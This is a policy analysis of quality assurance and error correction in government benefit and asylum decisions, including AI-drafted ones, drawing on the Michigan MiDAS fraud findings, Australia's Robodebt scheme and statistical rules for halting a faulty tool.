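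The most promising difference is that Social Security tried to remove the causes of errors. The Home Office, by contrast, kept a two-hour target for asylum interviews, although 77 percent of the decision makers in the survey disagreed that it gave them enough time. Sending caseworkers another memo wouldn't help if their interviews were too short. Between October 2024 and June 2025, about 18 percent of completed interviews needed a follow-up interview, compared with 2 percent at the time of the 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. The Home Office replied that interviews could last up to three hours and had averaged two hours and one minute. That average doesn't resolve the inspectors' concern, because a complicated claim may need much longer than a simple one.

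Studying errors takes time that managers could otherwise use to clear cases. Social Security's appellate office eventually assigned about 6 percent of its staff to long-range data projects. The office also had output standards, so good quality assurance is possible under a production target. But it raised its output first and then used some of the time it gained to study errors, whereas the Home Office raised its targets again.

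When AI drafts decisions, a quality-assurance programme has to correct both the officials who sign the drafts and the software that produces them. If a drafting tool regularly leaves out hospital records, a memo to an official who signed one of its drafts won't stop the tool from leaving them out again. Quality reviewers should also report the fault to the team that maintains the tool, and check new drafts after the fix. That team shouldn't be in charge of scoring its own software, or it will face the same temptation as the Board. VA's shorter checklist for automated claims shows how easily an agency can exempt software from questions it asks about people's work.

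### Judges' independence

Judges may object that this kind of review threatens their independence. If managers score their decisions and send them memos, judges may start deciding cases to please the reviewers instead of following the evidence. The Board made a version of this argument when it refused GAO's recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide cases. GAO replied that some variation is natural and that the study wouldn't force any judge to change a decision. The study could show whether judges had misunderstood the same rule, which training could correct. The recommendation was still open in March 2025.

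The Board's judges already face management pressure. Board officials said they consider how many decisions each judge completes when they evaluate performance. It's hard to see why studying the consistency of those decisions would threaten judges' independence more than counting them does.

The objection is stronger against reviews that push judges towards one result. A programme that mostly checks awards can do this even if every memo is correct. An auditor should count the memos about awards and denials separately, and check whether award rates change once the feedback starts. Software can also be one-sided if it warns about awards made without enough evidence but not about denials that ignore evidence.

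The kind of error the reviewer is correcting also matters. From fiscal 2020 to 2022, 14 percent of the errors that the Board's reviewers found in cases under the newer appeals system were failures to address an issue that was properly before the judge. A reviewer can point out such a failure without telling the judge how to decide the issue, whereas telling a judge to believe one doctor over another would be much closer to interference.

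Social Security took some care not to steer adjudicators towards a result. Its Insight software doesn't recommend one, and when the appellate office built a model to predict which claims would succeed, it used the predictions to decide which cases to work on first and hid them from the adjudicators. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers could promise not to use data from staff software in performance evaluations. That would make logging more acceptable to staff, but managers would still need to be able to act if they found someone signing files without reading them.

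ACUS wants agencies to use their data to improve decisions while preserving adjudicators' independence. It also advises agencies to consider whether rotating or permanent reviewers would better combine expertise with independent judgement. Ho, Marcus and Ray say judges may be more willing to accept feedback from reviewers who understand the daily demands of the job. A reasonable compromise is to let the judge make the final decision but require a written reason for rejecting a correction. Someone outside the judge's chain of command could then read a sample of those reasons, which would also show when the reviewers were wrong.

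The objection is much weaker for Home Office caseworkers. They aren't judges, and their managers can already send a decision back. The same goes for the state examiners who make most of Social Security's initial decisions. Both groups also work at the stages with the most cases and the least chance that anyone else will look at the file.

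## Correcting decisions after an audit finds a fault

If auditors read a random 400 of 20,000 decisions, each error they find represents about 50 in the whole caseload. The agency can easily correct the decision in the sample, but to help the other 49 or so claimants, it has to find out what went wrong, search for decisions with the same fault and reopen them. It also has to decide whether to keep using the tool. Meanwhile, it should suspend any debt collection or removal that rests on a suspect decision, because the search may take months.

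### Finding the cause

| Cause | How to confirm it | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The draft was sound and the reviewer's edit introduced the fault | That reviewer's similar decisions |
| A rule | Staff who apply the rule by hand get the same wrong result | Every decision under the rule, whoever made it |
| A template | The same wrong wording appears in unrelated claims | Every letter built from the template |
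| A model version | The version repeats the fault on the stored file, and the previous version doesn't | Every draft by that version on similar evidence |
| Input data | The software's copy of a record differs from the original | Every claim with data from the same source |

More than one of these causes can apply, since a reviewer who signs a faulty AI draft has missed the software's mistake.

For generative AI, staff should run the stored file several times. Suppose the current version leaves out a hospital record in 6 of 20 runs and the previous version never does. The current version is probably at fault, but most of its drafts on similar files would still have included the hospital records. Running those files again wouldn't show which claimants were affected, so staff have to read the original drafts. Staff can read the rules in rule-based software, but Thomas warned Congress that AI's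 lack of transparency could make errors in veterans' claims harder to detect.

Citron noted in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit grows with the number of decisions corrected. A claimant disputing one decision can rarely justify that cost, but an agency can spread it over everyone affected. This is a good reason to make the agency trace faults itself rather than wait for a claimant to prove one.

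Once staff know what caused a fault, they can search for other decisions it may have affected. Suppose one version of the AI drafted 4,000 decisions and could not read a certain hospital's forms. Staff search for the hospital's name, find 180 claims and read them all. They should also read some of the other 3,820, in case the name is misspelt or missing. If they read 200 of these and find no further examples, the rate among the 3,820 is probably below 1.5 percent, which could still mean up to 57 more people are affected.

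### The records an agency needs

An agency can trace a fault only if it saved four things when it made the decision. Staff need the software's original draft to see whether the fault began there, and the evidence shown to the software and the reviewer to see whether a document was missing or ignored. They need the reviewer's edits, with names and times, to separate the reviewer's mistakes from the software's. They also need the software version, including the template and any instructions given to the model, to work out which other decisions to search.

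People's later accounts can't replace these records. In a lawsuit over Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the agency's witness said an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case. But the judge noted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) that the log showed "batch", meaning the computer, beside each of the final steps. Those steps took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

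The agency should keep the records for at least as long as it can enforce the decision. When Australia's government sampled old benefit debts that it had calculated unlawfully, it could recalculate only a small proportion of them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*. Keeping medical files and drafts for a long time reduces people's privacy, so the agency should also limit who can open them.

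### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, made fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It used fixed rules rather than generative AI. When an employer's wage record conflicted with a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If claimants didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the system found that they had committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied intentionally giving false information. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not respond, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

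The agency made the problem worse by averaging wages over each quarter. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and correctly reports no earnings for the other eight. The average is $400 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden that amount in each of those eight weeks. Staff can search for this fault because it produces identical earnings week after week. The agency's notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 every week for almost three months.

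#### What the re-examination found

Michigan later re-examined the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The results in the first two rows below come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the total comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

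| Who handled the case | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted figure of 93 percent, which comes from an earlier, partial review. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much but had not intended fraud, so neither percentage is the share of people who owed nothing.

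The gap between the 85 and 44 percent error rates suggests that human involvement helped, but it doesn't measure how well people caught errors. The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received stronger ones. The published results also leave out how many flagged claimants the investigators cleared. If 85 percent of the flags they received were wrong, and they cleared no one who had committed fraud, they would have had to clear about 62,000 people, or 86 percent of those wrongly flagged, to bring the error rate down to 44 percent. If they cleared nobody, they caught no errors, and the lower error rate came entirely from stronger cases.

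It is also unclear how much human work the second row represents. The agency had earlier said these cases had "some level of staff involvement". In several of the lawsuit's cases, an employee opened the file and the computer then made the finding, which is very different from an investigation.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 staff-handled cases, of which the agency reversed 47.5 percent. Averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, and another 22.5 percent involved information that the agency got after the original decision. Only about 5 percent were clearly mistakes under the rules and evidence that staff had at the time, because there had been no overpayment.

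Staff had been applying the same decision rules as the software, so more careful staff would have made many of the same wrong findings. A reviewer can catch software departing from a rule, but is much less likely to catch a bad rule that the reviewer also has to follow. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, so some of those reversals reflect missing proof rather than proven innocence.

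A consultant had advised the agency to let examiners review the system's recommendations. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with a recommendation, which would have discouraged them from disagreeing.

Appeals would have corrected only a small share of the wrong fraud findings. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals but reversed 43,928 findings in the re-examination. Even if every appeal had succeeded, about 90 percent of the overturned findings would have been ones that nobody appealed.

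#### The remedy

The agency's director turned off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, but the rest of MiDAS kept running. A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes earlier warnings and includes testimony from Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, that his recommendations against the fraud rules "went unheeded".

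| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | Automatic fraud findings end after 22 months |
| 2016 | The agency re-examines more than 20,000 computer-only cases |
| Early 2017 | The state settles a federal lawsuit and agrees to review the findings |
| August 2017 | The agency completes the re-examination and is refunding $20.8 million |
| February 2019 | About 500 people have still not claimed their refunds |
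| July 2022 | The state's highest court allows claims for damages |
| January 2024 | A court approves a further $20 million in compensation |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement in which the agency agreed to match wages to particular weeks and to keep delaying collection while a fraud appeal was pending. That delay matters to claimants. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman protested on time but still lost his tax refund in June 2015. The agency cancelled its findings that September, almost ten months after billing him for $19,910, and returned the money.

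The refunds averaged less than $500 per reversed finding, partly because the agency had never collected many of the penalties. Democratic legislators objected that the refunds did not cover costs such as court fees and late-payment penalties. The later settlement compensated some people for hardship, but only a little over 3,000 people shared in it, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a page by the claimants' law firm. In 2019 the state's highest court had ruled that people must sue within six months of first losing money. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges that this ruling reduced the number of people who could be paid.

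Telling people about a correction is harder when the original fault was poor notice. The agency reconsidered Mendyk's case and mailed the result in October 2016, but the letter came back as undeliverable, as several earlier ones had. An agency should try phone numbers, employers or tax records before it treats a returned letter as notice. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) was a public appeal for help finding the last 500 people.

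### Robodebt and the rulings nobody appealed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was also rule-based, used similar arithmetic on a larger scale. From 2015, the government averaged people's income from tax records into two-week amounts and demanded repayment when these didn't match the income people had reported. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted it.

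In a March 2017 decision, a tribunal member held that averaging could not prove a debt. The responsible department did not appeal but kept using the method in other cases. In 2018 its lawyers advised against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants couldn't cite them. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official in charge of internal reviews admitted never having read a 2017 ruling against the scheme.

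The scheme ended in 2020. The government distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The department could have avoided much of this cost by accepting the early rulings or appealing one of them to a court.

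An agency doesn't have to change its rules every time it loses a case, since tribunals make mistakes and disagree with one another. But it should suspend similar decisions while it seeks a binding ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report trends in tribunal outcomes to senior executives every quarter, including cases they settled. If the reports left out settlements, an agency could hide a bad rule by settling with each claimant who challenges it.

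### A rule for stopping the tool

Managers under pressure to clear cases can always find a reason to wait for more evidence. An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance how many errors will stop the tool. Suppose auditors read a random 300 decisions a month and the agency accepts an error rate of up to 5 percent. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least k errors is:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(300, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 300

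Here C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions from 300. An error rate of 5 percent would produce 15 errors on average in 300 decisions. The table compares stopping at 16 errors, the first count above that average, with stopping at 22.

| True error rate | Chance of a halt at 16 errors | Chance of a halt at 22 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 43% | 5% |
| 8% | 97% | 70% |
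| 10% | Over 99% | 95% |

Stopping at 16 would often halt a tool that was just within the limit. Stopping at 22 is a reasonable compromise, with a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that has doubled the error rate to 10 percent. A tool with an error rate of exactly 5 percent, the limit, would have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, but about a 45 percent chance of at least one over a year.

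The rule is less likely to catch smaller faults. It would fail to halt a tool with an 8 percent error rate in 30 percent of months, and would fail two months in a row 9 percent of the time. If the agency issues 10,000 decisions a month, each missed month means another 800 wrong ones. One solution is to read a second sample of 300 decisions immediately whenever the first contains 16 to 21 errors. At an 8 percent error rate, the first sample would then lead to either a halt or a second sample 97 percent of the time.

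If auditors catch only 70 percent of errors and raise no false alarms, a tool with a 10 percent error rate will appear to have a 7 percent rate, and the rule will stop the tool less than half the time. In Michigan, a random sample of just 20 findings made by computer alone would have included about 17 that the state later reversed. But an auditor who checked those findings against the agency's own rules might have passed most of them.

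A limit on the total number of errors also won't catch a rare but serious fault. If a new version invents evidence in 1 percent of drafts, it adds only about three errors to the monthly sample. When auditors trace a serious fault to the software, the agency should search for other instances, even if the total is well below 22, and stop using the tool for the affected claims until it has fixed the cause.

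A halt can be partial: the agency can return to an earlier version of the tool or stop using it for one type of claim, as Michigan did with fraud findings. A full halt makes claimants wait longer because staff suddenly have to write every decision themselves. Someone who isn't responsible for output should have the authority to order the halt.

### Reopening denials and grants

Reopening a wrongful denial mainly requires money and staff time from the agency, and the claimant may receive years of back benefits. Reopening a wrongful grant can leave someone with a debt they can't pay, even though they didn't make the error. Because of the award, they may have signed a lease or let the deadline for claiming a different benefit pass. A refugee who loses status could be removed to a dangerous country, and later compensation could not undo that.

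Reopening some grants can still be justified, because wrong payments continue every month and other people with the same facts may have been refused. A fair approach is to correct future payments after giving the claimant notice and a chance to respond, but to recover past payments only from people who knew they weren't entitled to them. The agency would have to prove that knowledge with evidence, not infer it from an unanswered questionnaire as Michigan's system did.

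The hardest question is how far back to correct decisions. Between 2003 and 2020, Australian officials calculated debts by unlawfully spreading income from payslips across benefit periods, a practice separate from Robodebt. The Office of Impact Analysis (2025) argues against recalculating all the debts, noting that they were 19 years old on average and that people had fully repaid 97 percent of them. Reopening them would cause distress and take thousands of officials many years. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* explains that Parliament instead made the old method lawful retrospectively. Parliament also set up a scheme of fixed payments.

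That argument is strong where the records no longer exist, but weaker for the roughly 148,000 debts still outstanding, which the government could reduce or cancel without finding anyone to refund. Another concern, according to the Parliament of Australia, was that 35 to 40 percent of the sampled cases would have had a slightly higher debt under the correct method. An agency can avoid harming people in such cases by allowing a review to lower a debt but never raise it.

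The fixed payments are quick and need no old payslips, but they depend little on the size of the error. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, someone with a debt of A$1,999 can receive A$200, while someone with a debt of A$20,000 can receive A$600. People also have to apply, normally by 29 January 2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. Those who have moved or are ill may never apply.

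An agency that kept its records of recent AI-drafted decisions has much less excuse for making people apply for review or offering them fixed payments. It can identify the affected denials itself and decide each one again on the full file, starting with those of people who are still without income or facing removal.
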